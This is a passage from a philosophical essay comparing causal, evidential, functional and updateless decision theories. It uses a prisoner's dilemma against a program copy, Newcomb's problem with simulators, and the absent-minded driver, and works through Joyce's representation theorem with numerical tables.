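As she learns more about the disposition, she can infer less about the copy from her act, and defecting becomes preferable to cooperating. Jeffrey discusses two prisoners, Alma and Boris, who think alike in this way. He concludes that Alma's trouble is ignorance of what is moving her, not indecision about what to do. He therefore denies that she has a decision problem and recommends neither act.

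This is a lot to accept in order to keep causes out of the theory. Alma can presumably confess or stay silent as she pleases, even if some disposition makes one more likely. Accepting it also leaves the defector without a representation, because it removes the choice that was to be represented.

If the agent remains certain that the copy will act as she does, however, the probability that the copy cooperates stays at 1 given that she cooperates and at 0 given that she defects. The act with the better news value therefore keeps it until she decides. Jeffrey acknowledges this, but finds such lasting certainty "very hard to swallow as a real possibility". Two machines running the same computation on the same input seem to make it possible. But the rigidity of these conditional probabilities cannot show which act promotes the other, since the probability that the agent cooperates given that the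 copy does is equally constant.

### Rankings under a supposition

Joyce keeps causal beliefs in the theory. In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, he starts from two rankings. One ranks beliefs under suppositions, for example that X is at least as likely supposing C as Y is supposing D. The other ranks preferences in the same way. The propositions the agent can suppose include all her acts and the necessary proposition T. Supposing T is the same as supposing nothing.

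A supposition function assigns a probability to each proposition X on each supposition C. It must meet three conditions:

- Coherence: the probabilities on any one supposition obey the laws of probability.
- Certainty: supposing C gives C a probability of 1.
- Regularity: supposing C never makes X less probable than "X and C" was before.

Conditional probability meets these conditions, and so does causal revision, known as imaging. Imaging moves the probability of each world in which the agent doesn't perform the act to the world that would have resulted if she had. If she causally supposes that she cooperates, the copy's act stays the same, so the probability of "only the copy cooperates" moves to "both cooperate", and the probability of "both defect" moves to "only the agent cooperates".

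| | Supposing nothing | Conditional on cooperating | Causally supposing cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Only the agent cooperates | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Only the copy cooperates | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Both defect | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Value of cooperating | | $2.70 | $1.50 |

Conditioning doubles the first two probabilities and so preserves their ratio of nine to one. Joyce notes that conditioning is the only supposition function that always preserves such ratios.

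In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow traces how the theory's founders developed causal supposition. Gibbard and Harper assumed that each act would have a definite outcome if performed. Lewis and Skyrms assumed only that each outcome would have a definite chance. Joyce allows even the chances to be indefinite.

Gallow gives the example of a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" may both have probability zero. The simplest formula then values the bet at zero and wrongly permits taking it. Imaging avoids this error because it can divide a world's probability among several alternatives. In the dilemma, the choice between the simplest formula and imaging makes no difference as long as the copy has a definite act that the agent doesn't influence.

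Regularity already limits how far an agent's suppositions can differ from her beliefs, whereas unrestricted act-dependent probabilities had no such limits. The agent gives joint cooperation a probability of 0.45 and cooperating alone a probability of 0.05, so on the supposition that she cooperates, the probability that her copy cooperates must be between 0.45 and 0.95. Cooperating is then worth between $1.35 and $2.85, and by the same reasoning defecting is worth between $1.20 and $3.20.

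### The axioms and the joining of scales

Joyce's seven axioms, in plain words, are:

1. Supposing something the agent already regards as certain changes none of her beliefs or preferences.
2. On the supposition of C, she regards C as certain.
3. On each supposition, her beliefs obey the laws of comparative probability, her preferences obey Bolker's axioms, and the two cohere.
4. Her comparisons of likelihood between suppositions are complete and transitive, and they respect addition and regularity. She can also divide propositions finely enough to match any lower probability.
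5. Her comparisons of preference between suppositions are complete and transitive. A fully specified outcome is worth the same on every supposition, and two technical conditions allow real numbers to represent the ranking.
6. A chain of overlapping ranges of value connects any two suppositions.
7. Her preferences never imply odds that contradict her beliefs.

By the third axiom, she has a complete Bolker-style representation on each supposition, with a single probability measure and a desirability function that is unique apart from its unit and zero point. Armendt noticed that the Jeffrey–Bolker theory works for causal decision theory if one holds fixed what depends on the agent's act. Joyce's construction uses a similar idea, with a separate ranking for each supposition.

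We can't yet tell from these separate representations which act she prefers. We could measure value in dollars when she supposes that she cooperates, but on a different scale when she supposes that she defects, where $5 is 20 and $1 is 12. Nothing so far determines whether 12 on the second scale is better or worse than 3 on the first.

To join them, Joyce needs two points at which they agree, much as one can convert between thermometers by comparing their readings at freezing and at boiling. He takes two incompatible propositions on one supposition and two on the other, and matches them in preference. Say that a prospect worth $2 if she cooperates ranks equal to one valued at 14 if she defects, and one worth $1.50 ranks equal to one valued at 13. A difference of 1 on the second scale is then worth 50 cents, and the conversion is

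dollars = 0.5 × (value on the other scale) − 5.

This turns 20 into $5 and 12 into $1, as it should. Joyce proves that two such points always yield a conversion that puts every other comparison in the right order, and that no other conversion does. His proof needs the seventh axiom. Suppose a disjunction on one supposition and a disjunction on the other each combine a prospect worth $3 with one worth $1. The axiom requires her to prefer the disjunction that gives the $3 prospect the larger share of its probability.

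If two ranges of value don't overlap, a chain of other suppositions has to connect them. Joyce concedes that the desired representation doesn't strictly require this, and that he adds the sixth axiom "by fiat". In the dilemma, the ranges overlap between $1 and $3, so the agent can compare the two acts directly.

The completed theorem gives the agent exactly one supposition function and utilities that are unique apart from the choice of unit and zero. Joyce can determine the match probability, which Bolker's theorem left open, because he starts from comparisons of belief. The proof divides what the agent believes on each supposition into n equally likely parts, for increasingly large n, and shows that a part on one supposition is exactly as likely as a part on another. Comparing any proposition with a collection of these parts then determines its probability.

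Joyce has a further reason for not deriving beliefs from preferences alone. If an agent's preferences are bounded, she can satisfy Jeffrey's conditions on preference and still hold beliefs that violate the laws of probability. She might think X more likely than Y and also think "not X" more likely than "not Y". Mild desires also should not limit what someone can believe. He remarks that a Buddhist who had extinguished all desire could still think certain events unlikely.

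### The defector and the cooperator in one theorem

The agent now chooses the act with the highest value on the supposition that she performs it. Joyce holds that the evidential and causal rules share this principle and differ only in the kind of supposition they use.

With conditional supposition, she values cooperating at $2.70 and defecting at $1.40, so she cooperates. With causal supposition, the values are $1.50 and $3.00, so she defects.

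Both agents have the same utilities in dollars, and both think a match 90% likely when they suppose nothing. The defector assigns 0.5 to the copy's cooperation only when she supposes that she performs a particular act. Her unconditional probabilities still include her belief that the copy's act is tied to hers, so the 0.5 doesn't misreport her opinion about how closely the copy resembles her. Joyce's theorem therefore passes the test that Savage's and Bolker's each failed for one of the two agents.

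Joyce's formula also lets the defector describe the states however she likes. If she uses the match states, which raised the value of cooperating in Savage's formula, cooperating is still worth $1.50 in Joyce's, because a match is only 50% likely on the causal supposition that she cooperates. Defecting is still worth $3.00. Joyce considers this freedom essential because real decisions rarely come with the correct causal states already identified.

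If the agent is certain of a match but a mismatch is logically possible, Joyce's theorem can still represent her as defecting. She gives "only the agent cooperates" probability zero when she supposes nothing. When she causally supposes that she cooperates, the 0.5 she gave to "both defect" moves to that outcome. The theorem can therefore express Lewis's reason for defecting against such a partner, which Bolker's could not.

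The theorem doesn't determine which supposition an agent should use. A causal theorist has to add conditions to make the belief ranking reflect causal judgments, just as an evidential theorist has to add conditions to make it reflect conditional probability. Gibbard's and Armendt's theorems also needed additions, but Joyce, unlike them, doesn't try to infer from the agent's preferences which states she influences. He takes her causal beliefs as given, on the ground that they can't be analysed in terms of conditional probabilities alone. Anyone who, like Jeffrey, wants to explain those beliefs in other terms still has the hardest part of the work to do.

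### "My computation outputs cooperate"

Under a logical tie, if the algebra contains only worlds in which the two machines agree, the first two conditions on supposition imply that cooperating is worth more than defecting. Supposing "I cooperate" makes joint cooperation certain, and supposing "I defect" makes joint defection certain, so cooperating is worth $3 and defecting $1 on every permissible supposition. Imaging on "I cooperate" gives the same result, because the probability of "both defect" can move only to "both cooperate". To represent a defector, one has to restore the worlds in which the machines act differently, such as those in which one machine misfires.

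Once the mismatches are back, a third kind of supposition is possible, that the agent's computation has a different result. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a rule based on this supposition in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). They recommend that an agent treat her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. On this rule, she should cooperate in the dilemma against a twin, because the same function produces both choices.

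The rule differs from evidential decision theory. Suppose the agent thinks it 60% likely that the copy runs her program. If it doesn't, it runs another program that matches her choice 75% of the time, because the same person trained both. So the total probability of a match is again 0.9. Supposing a different output for her program changes the copy's act only if the copy runs that program. Otherwise, the copy remains 50% likely to cooperate. The table compares this case with one in which a shared program is only 30% likely and the other program matches her choice about 86% of the time.

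| Chance that the copy runs her program | Supposition | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Conditional | $2.70 | $1.40 |
| | Causal | $1.50 | $3.00 |
| | Output of the computation | $2.40 | $1.80 |
| 30% | Conditional | $2.70 | $1.40 |
| | Causal | $1.50 | $3.00 |
| | Output of the computation | $1.95 | $2.40 |

The third supposition favours cooperating in one case and defecting in the other, though a match is 90% likely in both. It favours cooperating when the chance of a shared program exceeds 3/7. All these probabilities meet Joyce's three conditions, so if the remaining axioms hold, his theorem can represent an agent who reasons this way. She need only be uncertain what her program will return and treat each answer as possible.

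Functional decision theory uses the same formula as counterfactual decision theory, which Gallow argues is a version of causal decision theory. But Gallow notes that Skyrms stipulated a special reading of the conditionals, which holds fixed everything the agent's choice doesn't causally influence, including the copy's act. On that reading, functional decision theory is a rival to causal decision theory rather than a version of it.

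### Supposing what a proof rules out

The difficulty comes when the agent can prove what her program returns, say "defect". Then "my program outputs cooperate" is a contradiction, given the rules of logic and the text of the program. Coherence requires a contradiction to have probability 0 on every supposition, but certainty requires whatever she supposes to have probability 1. No function can satisfy both, so Joyce's theorem gives no value for cooperating.

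If the algebra respects the proof, it contains no world in which her program outputs "cooperate". This is more serious than the problem of null acts, which Rényi–Popper measures can solve.

She could enlarge the algebra with impossible worlds, in which the program returns the wrong answer. Coherence and certainty are then compatible again, since "my program outputs cooperate" is no longer empty. But she has to decide what else is true in those worlds. Both copies presumably cooperate, but it is less clear what a third machine outputs if it runs a shorter program with provably the same outputs, or whether the arithmetic that the proof relied on still holds. Classical logic can't settle these questions, because everything follows from a contradiction, so she could derive that joint cooperation pays $100 as easily as that it pays $3.

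Yudkowsky and Soares use a graph instead. One node stands for the function's output, and arrows lead from it to everything that depends on that output, including both players' acts. To suppose that the output is "cooperate", the agent sets the node to that value, ignores whatever normally determines it, and follows the arrows. This creates no contradiction, since the node is just a variable with two possible values, and the resulting probabilities can satisfy Joyce's conditions.

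Her decision now depends on how she draws the arrows in her graph. If the graph connects her program to the copy's act, cooperating is worth $3. If it leaves them unconnected, she reaches the same answer as causal decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general method for constructing such graphs. The graph is easy to draw for an exact copy, but much harder for a program that merely resembles hers or reasons about her by other means.

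Some critics dispute the rule's verdicts even where the connection seems clear. In a 2018 review, Schwarz imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, and who thinks his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the function's output were "no children", the man would probably not exist. He values existing, even in misery, so under the rule he should have children. A defender could answer that the two men's circumstances were different enough that they computed different functions, but this again depends on how one draws the graph.

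In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about which function a machine computes. He imagines a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same there as here, the two calculators compute different functions. If it has the opposite meaning there, they compute the same function in different notation.

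A similar question is whether a copy whose buttons have swapped labels counts as computing the agent's function. Her choice may depend on the answer. If the copy does count, cooperating is worth $3 and defecting $1. If it doesn't, and she thinks it equally likely to cooperate or defect, cooperating is worth $1.50 and defecting $3.

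## Simulators, and choosing one policy for every copy

It is easier to say which machines compute the agent's function if the predictor in Newcomb's problem forecasts her choice by simulating her mind. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, argues that nobody could forecast a hard choice accurately in any other way. The predictor would have to measure the agent's brain and simulate how she responds to the boxes. If the simulation is conscious, as functionalists would say, someone looking at the boxes can't tell whether she is the person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty.

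Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider an agent who thinks it 50% likely that she is the simulation and who cares about what the real agent receives. If she is the simulation, taking one box gains the real agent $1,000,000. If she is real, it costs her $1,000. The expected gain is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000, or $499,500, so by the causal rule she should take one box.

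The argument depends on her caring about the real agent. A simulation that wants money only for itself gets nothing whatever it chooses. A selfish agent with the same even odds of being the simulation therefore loses $500 in expectation by taking one box. Neal supposes that the simulation sympathises with its original, or that both meant to give the money to charity. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* makes a similar assumption and concedes that the theory may fail at this point.

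For the same reason, the agent in the running dilemma gains nothing from doubting which room she is in. She wants dollars for herself, and defecting pays her more in either room. But suppose both players care only about the dollars paid in the first room, and each thinks she is equally likely to be in either room. If she thinks the other player is 50% likely to cooperate, cooperating is worth $2.75 on the causal rule and defecting is worth $1.75.

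### Which instance I am, as a state

In a Savage table for the simulated Newcomb problem, each state can specify which instance the agent is and what the other instance does. The entries are the real agent's winnings.

| | I am the simulation; the real agent takes one box | I am the simulation; the real agent takes both | I am real; the simulation takes one box | I am real; the simulation takes both |
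|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $0 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

This table accounts for the causal dependence by treating the content of the opaque box as a result of the state and the act together, rather than as a state. Taking one box rather than both gains $1,000,000 in the first two states and loses $1,000 in the other two. If s is her probability of being the simulation, the expected gain is 1,001,000s − 1,000, whatever she thinks the other instance does. She should take one box if s exceeds 1/1,001.

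The correlation between the instances remains. If all four states are equally likely, taking one box is worth $750,250 and taking both is worth $250,750. But if the simulation is perfect, the real agent always gets either $1,000,000 or $1,000. Savage's formula also gives weight to payments of $1,001,000 and $0, which nobody will receive. It still ranks taking one box higher, but by only half the actual difference between what one-boxers and two-boxers get.

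In other problems the remaining correlation matters more. Cooper and colleagues prove that, for a wide class of problems, a causal agent with suitable beliefs about which instance she is can always settle on the best policy, though she may also settle on a worse one. In their example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who wakes twice and decides each time, without remembering the first awakening on the second. Theodora's cooperation counts only if she cooperates both times. On each awakening, Theodora behaves as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea and followed the majority five times out of six. Dorothea therefore gives probability 6/7 to being one of the six simulations. The causal rule then lets her settle on cooperating with probability 0.88, 0.36 or 0. The first is the best policy available, and the second is the worst. If a tiny change in Dorothea's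 policy could make Theodora's behaviour change abruptly, a causal agent might have no reasonable beliefs that made the best policy acceptable to her.

Under functional decision theory, the agent would suppose that every instance of it changes at once. But Cooper and colleagues point out that an agent who may be a simulation influences either the prediction or the real choice, never both.

### "I take one box" and "every instance takes one box"

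So far, a proposition in the Jeffrey–Bolker algebra has been a set of possible worlds. But the simulation and the real agent both exist in every world the agent considers, so "I am the simulation" doesn't pick out a set of worlds. *Against Self-Location* (2024) describes this as pure self-locating uncertainty, which is uncertainty only about which observer one is, with all the physical facts fixed.

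The usual remedy, from Lewis, is to use centred worlds, which are possible worlds with one individual and one time marked. *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability* (2020) explains that self-locating probabilities have much the same structure as ordinary ones, but are spread over centred worlds. It also reports Andy Egan's result that ordinary propositions can be constructed from centred ones. An ordinary proposition is true or false of a whole world, whoever is marked in it. The agent can therefore keep a Boolean algebra, and Bolker's theorem applies if her ranking of centred propositions obeys his axioms.

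The larger algebra can separate what she does from what every instance does. Suppose she still thinks it 50% likely that she is the simulation, but the simulation is imperfect, so whichever instance she is, the other matches her choice 90% of the time.

| Proposition | Desirability |
|---|---|
| I take one box | $950,050 |
| Every instance takes one box | $1,000,000 |
| I take both boxes | $50,950 |
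| Every instance takes both boxes | $1,000 |

"I take one box" is worth less than "every instance takes one box" because it includes cases where the other instance takes both. If the agent is the real instance in such a case, she finds the opaque box empty. If the instances' choices are logically tied, the two propositions are true at the same centres, so they are the same proposition. When they differ, Bolker's axioms don't determine which is her option. An evidential theorist who thinks she controls only her own action will use "I take one box".

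Centred propositions also allow selfish preferences. In the running dilemma, if one player cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator gets $0 and the defector gets $5. The agent can rank the two players' centres differently although they belong to the same world.

### Policies as Savage acts

Savage's framework is easier to apply if acts are policies that cover every instance and states include only what is settled before any instance acts. Any other instance's behavior is then part of the act.

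For example, suppose the predictor always runs the simulation, but half the time ignores the result and instead fills the opaque box or leaves it empty with equal probability. The forecast is right 75% of the time. The policy of taking one box pays $1,000,000 if the predictor uses the simulation or fills the box at random, and nothing otherwise, so it is worth $750,000. The policy of taking both is worth $251,000. Cooper and colleagues get the same values for a predictor who tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate at all. In their version, the number of instances depends on the coin. Philosophers disagree about what probability an instance should give to having been simulated, but the policy calculation doesn't use that probability.

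The running dilemma fits this framework if the 90% match comes from an 80% chance that the copy runs the agent's program.

| Policy for the agent's program | Copy runs it (0.8) | Copy runs another program and cooperates (0.1) | Copy runs another program and defects (0.1) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $3 | $3 | $0 | $2.70 |
| Defect | $1 | $5 | $1 | $1.40 |

Savage's formula gives both of the cooperator's values here with a single set of probabilities, and neither policy dominates. The first column resembles the response state "the copy does what the agent does", but it describes an ordinary fact about the other machine that someone could check by reading its code. Nobody has to decide what the copy would have done if the agent alone had acted differently.

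The method applies only to copies that run the same program as the agent. If the copy ran a different program that tended to agree with the agent's because the same person had trained both, the agent's policy would not include the copy's act. The policy would then be correlated with the states again, and an agent who cooperated because of that correlation would again have no Savage representation over those states.

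### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, devised a case in which the instances are one person at two moments in the same night. A driver leaves a bar and has to take the second exit to get home, which is worth 4 to her. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If she passes both, she spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when she reaches one she can't remember whether she has already passed another.

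"Continue" is not a function from states to consequences here, because where the driver ends up after continuing at the first exit also depends on what she does at the second. Including her other move in the state, as in the table for the simulated Newcomb problem, would make the states describe her own conduct, and whether she reaches the second exit depends on what she does at the first. She can also be at both exits in one night, whereas exactly one of Savage's states is supposed to obtain.

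A policy does have a definite consequence in each state. Suppose that before she leaves, someone rolls a three-sided die twice and seals the results in two envelopes, one for each exit. She opens each envelope when she reaches its exit. The states are the nine pairs of rolls, and a policy is a list of the faces on which she will continue.

| Policy | Disastrous area | Home | Motel | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
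| Never continue | 9 states | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Continue on one face | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Continue on two faces | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4/3 |
| Always continue | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

If she continues with probability p, the value is p² + 4p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 2/3, so the best policy in the table is also the best overall. Savage's ranking must still cover all 3⁹ = 19,683 functions from the nine states to the three destinations. Only eight of these are policies, and the others include one that takes her home whatever the die shows.

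The difficulty comes when she reaches an exit and reconsiders. Drivers who follow the best policy reach the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so Piccione and Rubinstein find it natural for her to give probability 0.6 to being at the first. If she keeps that belief and evaluates every policy again, continuing with probability 1/3 has the highest expected payoff, 1.8, compared with 1.6 for her original plan. Yet a driver who had followed this new policy from the start would get an average payoff of only 1.

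In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) deny any inconsistency. On their view, she controls only her move at the exit where she is, and must take her move at the other as given. If she continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit, continuing now is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1, or 1.6. Leaving now is worth 0.4 × 4, which is also 1.6, so she is indifferent and has no reason to abandon her plan.

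This is the causal rule applied to one instance at a time, and it can leave a driver with a bad outcome if she starts from a bad plan. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) considers a driver who plans to leave at every exit. Under that plan, any exit she sees must be the first, so by the causal rule she should continue this once and get home by leaving at the second. If she follows this reasoning at every exit, she ends up at the motel.

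Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, ask what "mysterious psychic process" would convince the driver that changing her plan now is no evidence about what she will do later, in identical circumstances. They also report an approach in which she assumes that the policy she picks will govern this exit and any later one. Under that assumption, the only policy she would never want to revise is to leave at each exit with probability 5/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19 when judged from the bar.

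An evidential driver can keep to the original plan if she also forms her beliefs differently. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) study the causal rule paired with generalised thirding, which gives the 0.6 above, and the evidential rule paired with generalised double halving. Generalised double halving first assigns probabilities to the possible journeys, then divides each journey's probability equally among the exits on it. This gives the first exit a probability of 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. Both drivers continue with probability 2/3, so nobody could tell from this policy which rule a driver followed or how likely she thought it was that she had reached the first exit.

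In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997), Gilboa argues that a well-formulated decision problem never makes someone face the same choice twice on one path without being able to tell the occasions apart. He therefore replaces the driver with two agents, either of whom may reach the first exit. Their only symmetric equilibrium is the driver's best policy, but in another equilibrium one agent always leaves and the other always continues. The average payoff is then 2, because they get home whenever the agent who continues comes first. Piccione and Rubinstein object that no single driver could achieve this average, and doubt that anybody would see her own journey as a game between two such agents.

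*On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) separates the story from the formal model, and holds that a driver's forgetfulness is consistent with classical decision theory even if a particular way of drawing the decision tree is not. The policy table supports that view for planning at the bar, but it doesn't cover how the driver should reason once she is on the road.

### The price of choosing a policy

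An agent who chooses policies has to evaluate them with the probabilities she had before her evidence arrived. Updateless decision theory generalizes this into the rule that an agent should always follow the policy that looked best beforehand. The rule's most awkward consequences appear when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. Suppose that the predictor fills the large box if it forecasts that the agent would leave the small one on seeing the large one empty, and that 99% of its forecasts are correct. An agent who follows this rule takes both boxes if the large one is full.

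| Policy on seeing the large box empty | Forecast correct (0.99) | Forecast wrong (0.01) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the small box | $1,001,000 | $0 | $990,990 |
| Take the small box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

The first policy is much better on average, but an agent who follows it will occasionally see an empty box and refuse $1,000. If she applied either the causal or the evidential rule to what she knows at that point, she would take the money.

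Savage's account of preference given an event can't resolve the conflict, because "the large box is empty" is not an event in this table. An empty large box means that the forecast was wrong if her policy is to leave the small box, and right if her policy is to take it.

The earlier probabilities may also be hard to identify. The driver plans at the bar, but most people have never surveyed every problem they might meet. It is unclear what a person at that stage should already know. If she could already prove what her program returns, supposing any other policy would mean supposing a contradiction. The causal and evidential rules need only her present opinions, which for the causal rule must include opinions about influence.

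Policy choice also requires the instances to want the same thing. Piccione and Rubinstein mention an interpretation from J. R. Isbell (1957), in which the forgetful decision maker is an organisation whose many agents share its interests. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) similarly notes that one can describe a team game as a decision problem with imperfect recall. Each player in the running dilemma wants dollars for herself, but they all rank the policies the same way because the payments are symmetric.

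Without that symmetry, they may disagree. Suppose joint cooperation pays $5 in the first room and 50 cents in the second, while joint defection still pays $1 in each. Before the agent knows which room she is in, she expects $2.75 from a policy of cooperating in both rooms and $1 from defecting in both. If she then learns she is in the second room, sticking to the cooperative policy gets her 50 cents, while joint defection would have paid her $1.

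Defenders of policy choice answer that a common purpose makes many decisions the decisions of one agent, and that good advice shouldn't set her decisions against each other. This is persuasive for the driver, who will live with the same outcome whichever of her decisions led to it, but less so for two players who will go their separate ways and each spend their own money.

Others think the two sides are answering different questions. MacAskill takes a similar view in his critique of functional decision theory. Cooperating could be the best policy for all instances while defecting is the best act for one of them, just as a good rule can require a bad act in a particular case.

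Supporters of updateless decision theory reply that we should judge a decision rule by letting it make every choice in a problem and seeing how well it does. For the comparison to be fair, the problem has to be calibrated, meaning that the agent's probabilities match the frequencies that her rule produces. The running dilemma isn't calibrated for a convinced follower of either rule. The agent thinks herself 50% likely to cooperate, but a convinced defector defects every time, so a copy that matches her 90% of the time cooperates in only a tenth of her games. With that probability, her causal values are $0.30 for cooperating and $1.40 for defecting. She therefore earns $1.40 on average, not the $3.00 calculated from the 50% probability.

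Calibration has its own drawbacks. It gives probability zero to any act that the rule never selects, which brings back the evidential rule's difficulty with null acts. Lewis also wanted decision theory to advise people who are only partly rational and may know themselves poorly, such as someone who misjudges how often she cooperates. And the calibrated defector can still say that cooperating in any particular game would have cost her a dollar or two.

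If the defector had to write one program for both machines before the game, she would write "cooperate", because writing it would cause both machines to cooperate. She and the cooperator therefore rank the policies in the same order. But the causal case for committing to a policy depends on when the chooser commits. Cooper and colleagues note that if a predictor relied on the chooser's DNA, no commitment she made after birth could influence the prediction, so the causal rule would still recommend taking both boxes. Likewise, once the copy's program is running in the other room, the defector sees no reason to cooperate, even though she would have programmed both machines to do so.
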